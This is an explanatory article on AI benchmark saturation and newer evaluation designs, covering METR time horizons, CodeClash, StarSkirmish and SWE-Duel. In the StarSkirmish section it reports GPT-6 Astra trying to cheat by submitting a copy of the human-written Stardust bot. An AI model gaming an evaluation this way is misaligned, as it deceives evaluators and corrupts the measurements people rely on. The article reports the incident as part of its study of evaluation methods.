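Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports of test results that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and dropped those with unclear scoring or too little leaderboard data. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark that might be related to saturation. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

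They had six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark last longer.

| Expected to slow saturation | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | A difference, largely explained by age |
| Human authorship | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-curated tests did better at similar ages |
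| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No meaningful difference |
| Being newer and less widely used | By age, citations and use in reports | Age mattered, but use didn't once age was taken into account |
| Tasks not built from templates | 46 without, 14 with | No significant difference |

Age complicates most of these comparisons. Developers and researchers have had longer to work on older benchmarks, so any property common among new benchmarks will seem to protect against saturation. The multilingual benchmarks were 33 months old on average, and the English-only ones were 49 months old. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, saturated more often, but they were also about 20 months older than the rest.

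Age alone does not have a large effect. Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that includes all the properties together, age and the number of questions are the two most consistent predictors, with larger tests less saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from the index itself, because its formula includes the number of questions, $n$. With top scores of 94% and 92% again, $S$ falls from 0.91 for 1,000 questions to 0.38 for 100,000, even though the gap between the models is the same.

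Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on private test data alone to prevent saturation, but their study had only four private benchmarks. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would have produced that result about 7% of the time, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit. It is good evidence that private benchmarks can saturate, but it doesn't show that they saturate as fast as public ones. It also gives no reason not to use them to stop models from memorizing the answers.

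The evidence that expert curation delays saturation is stronger, though the groups again differed in age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-curated tests that had stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure. The first version of ARC-AGI has since become saturated, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5% in 2026. Good design may delay saturation, but the study gives little reason to expect it to prevent saturation.

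### The tests that Artificial Analysis retired in 2026

Benchmarks can quickly stop telling the best models apart. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, it dropped three tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming). According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the best models had largely mastered all three. On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.7%. The article suggests that contamination, or developers tuning their models to well-known tests, could partly explain the high scores, but it gives no evidence of how much.

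In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because it was saturated, and added two tests of professional work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. In October, the company removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge.

By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had dropped six of the ten tests in its January index. It kept revised versions of AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam, and replaced Terminal-Bench with a newer version. Saturation wasn't the only reason for these changes, since the company was also moving towards agentic work and private questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 retired tests, compared with nine in the current index.

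Harder tests solve the ceiling problem, but they are often small because long tasks are expensive to write and run. The next table shows the gap between first and third place, in standard errors, on three tests that were new to the index when Artificial Analysis published their scores in October. The standard errors are calculated with the full number of tasks.

| Test | Tasks | First | Third | Gap in standard errors |
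|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 60% | 3.7 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 42% | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 63% | 58% | 0.6 |

Only HLE-Diamond clearly separates its top three models. FrontierCode was released on the same day as these results. Its tasks were private and its best score was below 50%, but by this measure it already couldn't reliably separate first place from third. Comparing the models task by task might separate them better.

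Developers also call a benchmark "saturated" when one model gets nearly everything right. OpenAI wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the hardest tier of FrontierMath with 98%. If the fifth-best model scored 60% on that test, the test would still separate the leading models well, and $S$ would be low. But the test could not measure any further progress by the leader.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

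When a benchmark becomes too easy, a simple solution is to delete the easy questions. Artificial Analysis did this when it left out the 30 CritPt problems that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts.

Deleting these problems doesn't change the order of those seven models. They all had full marks on the deleted problems, so the deletion only widens the gaps between their scores. But a model outside the group can gain on them, because the deletion may remove some of its mistakes.

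| | 30 deleted problems | 40 kept problems | Full set | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | 30 | 22 | 74% | 55% |
| Outsider | 27 | 24 | 73% | 60% |

The model that wasn't used to choose the hard subset is slightly behind on the full set but 5 points ahead on the subset. Models released later weren't used to choose it either, so a hard subset can slightly exaggerate progress.

The bias is much worse if the questions are chosen because one model failed them. Suppose two equally good models each solve 80 of 100 problems, with unrelated mistakes. If a tester keeps only the 20 problems the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second about 80%. On a repeat run the first model would probably do better than 0%, because some of its failures were bad luck, but it would still be at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis' rule required seven models to agree, which avoids the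 extreme version of this bias.

Luck affects the milder rule too. If seven models each had a 98% chance of solving a problem on any attempt, the chance of 35 successes in a row would be 49%, so about half of such easy problems would stay in the "hard" subset.

Filtering out the problems that models solve also raises the share of problems with wrong official answers, because models rarely match a wrong answer. If 5 of 70 problems were faulty and all 5 remained in a 40-problem subset, their share would rise from 7% to 12.5%. Version 2 of CritPt contains revised problems, which should help.

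A score on a hard subset also means something different from a score on the original test. Claude Opus 5.5's 61% is its success rate on problems that at least one of seven strong models had failed at least once. It would score higher on research-level physics problems of the kind CritPt's creators set out to collect. Other testers avoid this filtering by using tasks whose difficulty rises as models improve.

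### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their *time horizon*. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is usually how long a task takes a human expert when a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing it. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

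To find the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. With the usual logarithmic scale for time, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

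where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that human time takes the place of a difficulty estimated from the models' own scores.

The time-horizon scale has no maximum, but it can still saturate because the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. METR (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. If an agent still succeeds on 80% of the longest tasks, estimating its 50% horizon requires extrapolating beyond the data. The result then depends on $\beta$, which sets how steeply the fitted curve falls. If the longest tasks take 16 hours, the estimated horizon would be 32 hours with $\beta$ = 2, 64 hours with $\beta$ = 1, and 256 hours with $\beta$ = 0.5.

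This became a practical problem in early 2026. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models using a larger set of tasks. A few weeks later, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, many with human times that were estimated rather than measured. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

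### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR responded with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new measurements aimed at the abilities that matter for automating AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two main changes. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks whose results need human judgement.

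Progress has continued on the longer tasks. According to figures from the news site The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold per year. That rate also fits the older measurements. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, it gives about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that many other growth rates would fit too.

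The open-ended tasks gave different results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models could still improve a lot on these tasks, but a count of useful evaluations would give every model zero, which separates them no better than if they all got 100%. Akhtar and colleagues would call such a measure stagnated. METR's finer scores may still show differences between the models.

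Human times matter more for longer tasks but are harder to obtain, because someone has to be paid for a week or more per attempt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which remains untested.

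Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that the relationship is a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line, which is reassuring for comparisons among recent models, as long as it also holds for the new, longer tasks.

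How well these results carry over to ordinary work is a separate dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style horizons extrapolated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is criticizing the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured those horizons directly. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human completion times are those of a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project.

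### When saturation is good news

A benchmark can saturate because models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near its ceiling may reflect real mastery. The test then no longer helps rank the models, but it still shows that they can do the task, so someone who needs a model for it can ignore small differences in score and choose by price or speed.

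A model can pass 97% of the time and still be too unreliable to use unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, tested this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four closely related versions. The top five models each got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, so the test looks saturated. When a model had to succeed on all four prompts in a family, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

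Much of that drop is expected when a model must succeed four times in a row. If each prompt were an independent attempt, success rates of 98% and 96% would fall to 92% and 85%. The observed range is somewhat wider, so the stricter rule also seems to reveal some differences in reliability. It makes the benchmark better at ranking, too. With the square-root formula, $S$ falls from about 0.85 to about 0.48, although the prompts are the same. Most of the remaining mistakes involve images. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models studied, and extra reasoning helps much less with images than with text. For users who work only with text, the strict scores may understate how close models are to passing this test.

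## How do tournaments between programs written by AI models work?

Unlike a test with an answer key, a contest has no highest possible score, because the opponents can improve too. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to rank eight models. Each model writes and revises a *bot*, a program that plays without further help, and the bots then play one another.

In CodeClash the only goal is to win, and the model has to decide what to build, test and write down. Most coding tests give the model a narrow job, such as fixing one bug.

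### One CodeClash tournament

Two models each start with a copy of the same *codebase*, a folder of program files containing the rules of the game, the software that runs it, and a simple working bot. The instructions describe the game in a few sentences and suggest building analysis tools or keeping notes. Each round has three steps.

1. **Edit.** The models work separately, for up to 30 turns each. On every turn, a model writes a short explanation and one command for the harness to run. Yang and colleagues also set a limit of $1 per model per round, but no model ever reached it.
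2. **Compete.** The arena checks that both bots run. If only one does, its author wins the round. If both do, they usually play 1,000 games, and the bot with the better overall result wins.
3. **Copy the logs.** The arena puts records of those games into both codebases, and the next round begins.

A model has no memory of earlier rounds, so it has to store any information for later rounds in its codebase. It has no access to its opponent's code. After 15 rounds, the model that has won more rounds wins the tournament. If the models are tied, the one that won a round most recently wins.

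Each round has so many games that a slightly better bot is likely to win it. A bot with a 52% chance of winning each game has about a 90% chance of winning more than half of 1,000 games, and at 55% it will almost certainly win the round. The same bot can therefore win round after round until one of the models makes a change big enough to affect the result.

### Snakes and memory cells

In BattleSnake, each bot controls a snake on an 11-by-11 board. Every turn, the bot receives the positions of all the snakes and food, and returns one of four directions. Snakes lose health each turn and regain it by eating, which also makes them longer. A snake dies if it hits a wall, its own body or another snake's body. If two snakes collide head-on, the longer one survives. A good bot estimates how much open space each move would leave and looks several turns ahead for collisions.

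Core War, which dates from 1984, is more abstract. Two programs share the same simulated memory and take turns executing one instruction each. The aim is to make the other program execute an invalid instruction, which stops it. *Dwarf*, a classic program with only four instructions, repeatedly moves a pointer forward by four cells and writes an invalid instruction there. Other programs copy themselves around the memory so that some copies survive. The strongest programs usually combine attack and defence.

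The other four arenas are Halite (a fight for territory on a grid), no-limit Texas Hold'em poker, RoboCode (tank battles) and RobotRumble (battles between teams of small robots).

### The 2025 standings

Eight models make 28 pairs. Each pair played ten tournaments in each of the six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Yang and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the tournament results.

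| Model | Overall | Core War | Halite | Poker | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,389 | 1,641 | 1,408 | 1,248 | 1,423 |
| GPT-5 | 1,360 | 1,199 | 1,522 | 1,599 | 1,293 |
| o3 | 1,343 | 1,348 | 1,576 | 1,277 | 1,309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,223 | 1,339 | 1,111 | 1,233 | 1,361 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,200 | 926 | 1,185 | 1,429 | 1,092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,125 | 1,043 | 1,186 | 978 | 1,044 |
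| Grok Code Fast | 1,004 | 1,170 | 824 | 886 | 1,016 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 1,057 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall and led in BattleSnake, Core War and RobotRumble, but it came fourth in poker, behind GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 led in poker and RoboCode, and o3 led in Halite.

The overall ratings give Sonnet 4.5 an expected win rate of 54% against GPT-5. The ratings for individual arenas imply that it would win 93% of Core War tournaments against GPT-5 but only 12% of poker tournaments. Sonnet 4.5's overall lead therefore depends on which games Yang and colleagues included, and a second arena like poker would probably have put GPT-5 first.

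These standings are also old. In March 2026 the project's site, CodeClash, still listed the same eight models and no newer ones, with ratings within six points of those in the table.

### Did the models learn from losing?

In a 15-round tournament, a losing model has many chances to work out what went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. o3's win rate fell from 65% overall to 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models couldn't rethink a failed strategy.

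The comeback rates don't show on their own whether the losing models responded sensibly. When one model comes back, the other loses its lead, so models can't all come back often and also hold their leads. Both models also keep their codebases between rounds, so the better bot in round 3 is usually still the better bot in round 4. If a model wrote the better first bot in 71% of its tournaments and neither side ever changed anything important, it would win 71% of its rounds and never recover from a loss. The rates show that leads last, but judging the responses requires looking at what the losing models did.

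Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read records of the models' work and judge, for each round, whether a model had seen anything that could justify its edits, whether it made unsupported claims about why it had lost, and whether it tested its changes. Three of the researchers labelled 100 of the same records by hand, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5's on 88% to 94% of them, depending on the question.

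Every model except the two Claude models made edits unsupported by the logs or its own tests in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. A typical mistake was to read only the opening lines of one game's log, which ended well before the deciding moment, and then state confidently why the game was lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such unsupported claims in more than 17% of its rounds overall and 46% of its BattleSnake rounds. It still tested its changes more often than any other model, in 56% of rounds, compared with half for GPT-5 and about a fifth for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

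However, o3 came third overall, only 17 points behind GPT-5. One possible reason is that GPT-5, as judge, had to count an edit as unjustified if the model got the idea from general knowledge and never tested it. For example, avoiding spaces too small for the snake is standard advice in BattleSnake, and a model can follow it without opening a log. The judge's findings are therefore better evidence of how the models worked than of how good their changes were.

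Seeing the opponent's code didn't reliably help either. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave three models a copy of the opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points compared with the usual setting. GPT-5 looked in only 13% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. (The paper's main text places this experiment in Core War and its appendix places it in Halite. The win rates fit Halite much better.)

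The codebases also became messier. People usually create fewer new files once a software project's structure is in place, but the models kept adding them at a nearly constant rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. In one BattleSnake tournament, it wrote 13 files with names starting "analyze_", most of which did the same thing to a different log. By contrast, o3 created fewer than five files per tournament. Messy code lowers a model's rating only if it leads to a worse bot, so the ratings don't measure whether anyone could maintain the code afterwards.

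### Playing against programs written by people

Ratings among eight models show which of them writes better bots, but all eight could be bad at it, so Yang and colleagues also used bots written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's bot. In their summary of *CodeClash* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they claim more broadly that top models lose every round against expert human programmers.

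A later version of the paper adds two ladders of human-written programs, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. Yang and colleagues played every program on a ladder against every other and ranked them by Elo rating. A model starts with the code of the weakest program and plays seven rounds against each opponent in turn, carrying its codebase from one opponent to the next. To move up, it has to win the last round and enough of the others. The threshold is a majority in the main text but more than two of the seven in the appendix. The model's score is the rank of the strongest opponent it beat in the best of five runs.

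According to the appendix, ranks count up from the weakest program, so 58 and 264 would be perfect scores. The next table lists the ladder scores beside the same models' tournament ratings.

| Model | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | Core War rating | Core War ladder (of 264) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,423 | 43 | 1,641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1,293 | 51 | 1,199 | 201 |
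| GPT-5 mini | 1,092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,044 | 54 | 1,043 | 233 |

Strangely, GPT-5 mini got past all but one of the programs on the RobotRumble ladder and all but four on the Core War ladder, even though it came fifth overall in the tournaments and had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating in both arenas but stopped much earlier on both ladders.

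These four models rank in nearly the reverse order on the ladder and in the tournaments. The rank correlation is −0.8 in both arenas, where 1 means the same order and −1 means exactly the reverse. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the ladder rankings as "broadly consistent" with the tournaments, and cite this as evidence that their findings don't depend on the details of the setup. Four models are too few to show that success in one contest goes with failure in the other, but these results don't support the claim of consistency.

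GPT-5 mini may really be better at climbing. Opponents on the ladder never change, so the model only has to beat one fixed program at a time. It also gets far more practice, because reaching the top of the RobotRumble ladder takes about 400 rounds, compared with 15 in a tournament. Most climbs ended because the model lost the last round against an opponent, even though it hadn't lost most of the rounds. That would hurt a model that keeps changing a winning bot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually used 23 of its 30 turns and often changed more than 400 lines of code in a round, while GPT-5 mini rarely used more than 15 turns and made most of its edits early on. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came second on both ladders, also made small edits. This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it.

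Luck is a less likely explanation, because when three of the models climbed again with a different harness, each finished within two ranks of its earlier score.

The published ranks may instead count down from the strongest program. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have beaten only the 16 weakest of the 58 RobotRumble programs, and GPT-5 mini only two. The Core War totals, out of 264, would be 64 for GPT-5, 60 for Sonnet 4.5, 32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-5 mini. The rank correlation with the tournament ratings would be 0.8 in both arenas, which would explain the claim that the rankings agree. This reading would also fit better with the lost rounds against the expert's bot and with the paper's conclusion that a substantial gap to human experts remains.

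The paper's wording counts against this reading. Yang and colleagues define the ranks from the weakest up, name GPT-5 mini as the best model on both ladders, and treat higher ranks as better when they compare harnesses. They have published the ranked lists and the scripts, so someone could settle the question by checking which programs each model beat. Until someone does, the ladders are weak evidence about how the models compare with each other or with people.

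Even if higher rank numbers are better, GPT-5 mini's rank of 57 doesn't make it the second-best RobotRumble programmer. Each human program earned its rank by playing all the others without changing, whereas the model could revise its bot for every new opponent. A fair comparison would require entering the model's final bot, unchanged, in the full human tournament, which is close to what StarSkirmish does.

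### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, published the first version of this contest on 26 September 2026. Each model gets one hour, instead of a fixed number of turns, to write a bot for StarCraft: Brood War. In this strategy game, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. (Models can also play it directly, but Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, found none that got beyond beginner level.)

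All the bots play the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, on three maps. A game ends when one side has lost all its buildings. If that hasn't happened after 60 minutes, the side that has killed more units and destroyed more buildings wins. During the hour it has to write its bot, the model can compile it, play practice games against other bots, and read summaries of those games. The harness then collects the bot, and the model can't change it afterwards. LLM Skirmish (2026), a similar contest from February, has five rounds and lets models revise their strategies between them.

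Ten models each wrote five bots in separate runs. Nine competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots brought the total to 62 entrants. Each entrant played every other six times, for 366 games per entrant and 11,346 in total. McPheeters calculated Elo ratings from all the games and gave each model the average rating of its five bots, so one lucky run matters less than it would under the best-of-five rule on the CodeClash ladders.

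The rating then becomes a score in two steps. First, the Elo formula gives the expected win rate of a bot with rating $R$ against each of the 12 bots that came from outside the models. The average of those 12 win rates is $G(R)$. The second step rescales it:

$$\text{score}(R) = 100 \cdot \frac{G(R) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}{G(R_{\text{strongest}}) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}$$

The weakest demonstration bot, Four Gate Dragoon, scores 0, and the strongest human-written bot, Stardust, scores 100. These reference points give the score a meaning that an Elo rating alone lacks, but the score is easy to misread. Suppose there were only three reference bots, with ratings of 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800.

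| Model's rating | Score | Expected win rate against the strongest bot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,400 | 50 | 9% |
| 1,600 | 76 | 24% |
| 1,800 | 100 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 118 | 76% |

A model with a score of 50 wins far fewer than half its games against the strongest bot and gets most of its points by beating weaker ones. The scale continues past 100, so a model that overtook Stardust could still raise its score.

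McPheeters called GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 "functionally tied" at the top. Those two and GPT-6 Sol were clearly ahead of the other seven models.

About a week later, in an ongoing StarSkirmish contest separate from the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra tried to use a bot written by a person (Lane, 2026, *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*). *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家, identifies the bot as Stardust. McPheeters removed the copied code and let the model's bot continue. An exact copy of Stardust should score about 100 on the benchmark without any programming by the model, so an arena needs to control what its competitors can download.

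### The October version

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 15 October, gives new results for nine models. Each model now ran in its developer's harness, at the highest effort setting available and without internet access. McPheeters also replaced the Elo-based score with a win rate against ten competitive bots written by people and three demonstration bots.

GPT-6 Astra was now alone in first place, with GPT-6.1 Sol second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored between 37 and 39. The harnesses, effort settings and scoring all changed at once, so the results don't show what broke the tie between Astra and Opus 5.5.

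This contest is far from saturated. GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against three leading human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. People had spent much more than an hour on those bots, though. McPheeters also notes that real tournaments between human-written bots are considerably harder than these matches on three maps.

The five runs per model also show roughly how much the result of an hour's work varies. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each bot played 234 games, so luck in the games gives its win rate a standard error of up to 3.3 points. With that much luck, the best and worst of five equally good bots would typically be as much as 7 or 8 points apart. Most of the spread for Astra and Opus 5.5 could therefore be luck, but Argon does seem to write much better bots in some runs than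 in others.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them. Practising against strong opponents may help, but a model that gets a decent bot working quickly also has more time to practise. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

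The 13 practice opponents are the same 13 opponents that determine the score, so a model can tune its bot to beat them. In the September version, 49 of a bot's 61 opponents were bots by AI models that it had never practised against, and those games counted towards its rating. The October version dropped these opponents, which lets McPheeters add a new model without replaying any old games. But the score now gives less information about how a bot would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

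### Do the scores agree with other coding tests?

In September, McPheeters argued that StarSkirmish measures more than skill at one game, because its scores correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. The closest matches were Vals IOI, a set of olympiad programming problems, and WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks that Epoch AI also uses. McPheeters used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two tests. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, then

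$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With so few models, even a high correlation can be weak evidence. Only six of the ten had WeirdML scores. If two tests rank six models in the same order except for two swaps between neighbours, $\rho$ is 0.89, which just passes the usual 5% significance test. With a third such swap, it falls to 0.83 and no longer passes. With all ten models, the threshold for significance is about 0.65. When a new test is compared with many existing ones, the closest matches will also usually look closer than they really are.

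A strong correlation would also mean less if the list included both flagship models and small, cheap ones. Flagships tend to do better on almost any hard test, so two tests of quite different skills could rank the models in much the same order.

By October, StarSkirmish agreed less with some other benchmarks. Its correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was only 0.26, and it no longer followed Terminal-Bench 4.0 closely. It still tracked Vals IOI and WeirdML, though WeirdML now covered only seven of the nine models. McPheeters suggests that developers may be tuning their models for the best-known benchmarks, while less popular tests of hard coding still agree with each other.

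Nine models are too few to tell whether that is right, because a correlation of 0.26 among them is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The models had also changed since September. The new list left out GLM 5.3, Grok 4.7 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, which had all finished in the lower group. If weaker models do badly on both tests, leaving them out lowers the correlation even when neither test has changed.

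McPheeters found GPT-6 Astra tied for only fourth among the nine models on the Intelligence Index. Twelve days later, version 5 of the index put Astra one point behind the leader, so the same StarSkirmish results might match the new index better than the old one.

The gap with Terminal-Bench is more interesting, because both tests involve long coding work at a command line. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full were near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and near the bottom of StarSkirmish. In a list of nine, moving two models six places each is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.4 or less. Tuning might explain why these two did so well on Terminal-Bench, but McPheeters' records suggest another explanation for at least one of them. Muse Wonder Full rarely or never practised against the strongest bots, which would lose it games in StarSkirmish but wouldn't matter on Terminal-Bench, where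 there are no opponents.

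## Can AI models write the tests for one another?

In CodeClash and StarSkirmish, the opponents can improve, but people chose the games. In another kind of contest, the models also write the problems for one another to solve.

Having models write the tests for one another could help with two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks: public tasks leak into training data, and a fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve. Replacing the tasks regularly helps with leaks but not necessarily with difficulty, because new bug reports from human programmers are probably no harder than old ones. If the competing models write new tasks for each test, none can have trained on them, and better models may write harder ones. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark with both properties *self-scaling*.

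The idea is much older than AI. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each left 30 problems with a notary. Whoever solved more of the other's problems within 50 days would win. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) copied this format by having 19 AI models write mathematics problems for one another. SWE-Duel, published in October 2026, applies it to software.

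### How SWE-Duel works

Two agents take turns as Red, which hides a bug in a real software project, and Blue, which has to find and fix it. The 15 projects span five programming languages and include the web framework Flask and the database toolkit SQLAlchemy. Red creates each task in three separate sessions, with no memory carried over between them.

1. Red adds a new feature to the project, with a description and tests. The feature tests and the project's existing tests must all pass.
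2. A new session puts a subtle bug into the feature and writes tests that detect it. The visible tests must still pass. The bug tests, which stay sealed, must pass on the version without the bug and fail on the version with it.
3. Another new session of the same agent gets only what the opponent will get: the project, the description, the changed code and the feature tests. It has to repair the bug without being told that there is one.

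Red has five attempts to get a task through all three checks. The Blue agent then reviews the change as if an outside contributor had submitted it. Its instructions don't mention a bug, and it may edit the code or leave it alone. The result depends on three sets of tests:

$$S_{\text{Blue}} = S_e \, S_f \, S_b$$

Here $S_e$, $S_f$ and $S_b$ are 1 if the existing tests, the feature tests and the sealed bug tests pass, respectively, and 0 if they don't. Blue wins if all three are 1, and otherwise Red wins. Blue can't win by deleting the feature, because the feature tests would fail, or by approving the change as it is, because the bug tests would fail. The agents then swap roles.

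One task added a function to SQLAlchemy to look up a value in a cache, or create and store the value if it isn't there. A program can deliberately store `None`, Python's value for "nothing", in a cache. The buggy function treated a stored `None` as a missing entry and replaced it. No visible test stored `None`, so all the visible tests passed. The sealed test did, and a successful Blue agent fixed the function by checking whether the entry existed instead of looking at its value.

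The agents write their tasks before the matches begin, and every opponent gets the same ones. The tasks are therefore fresh for one tournament, and Minn and colleagues recommend writing new ones for the next and retiring any that become public. The *SWE-Duel* software package lets others do this with models they choose. New tasks can still resemble old ones. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models writing problems for programming contests mostly recombined known techniques, and only 23% of the problems had a novel or creative design.

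### The 2026 tournament

The main tournament had 1,500 turns and 11 participants, each a model in a particular harness. Ten of them all played one another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later for five matches. Each participant was supposed to write one task per project. The next table leaves out turns in which the task was missing. The harness is mini-swe-agent unless the table names another.

| Rank | Participant | Tasks written (of 15) | Turns won as Red | Turns won as Blue |
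|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 (Codex CLI) | 13 | 13.1% | 98.3% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 27.3% | 85.7% |
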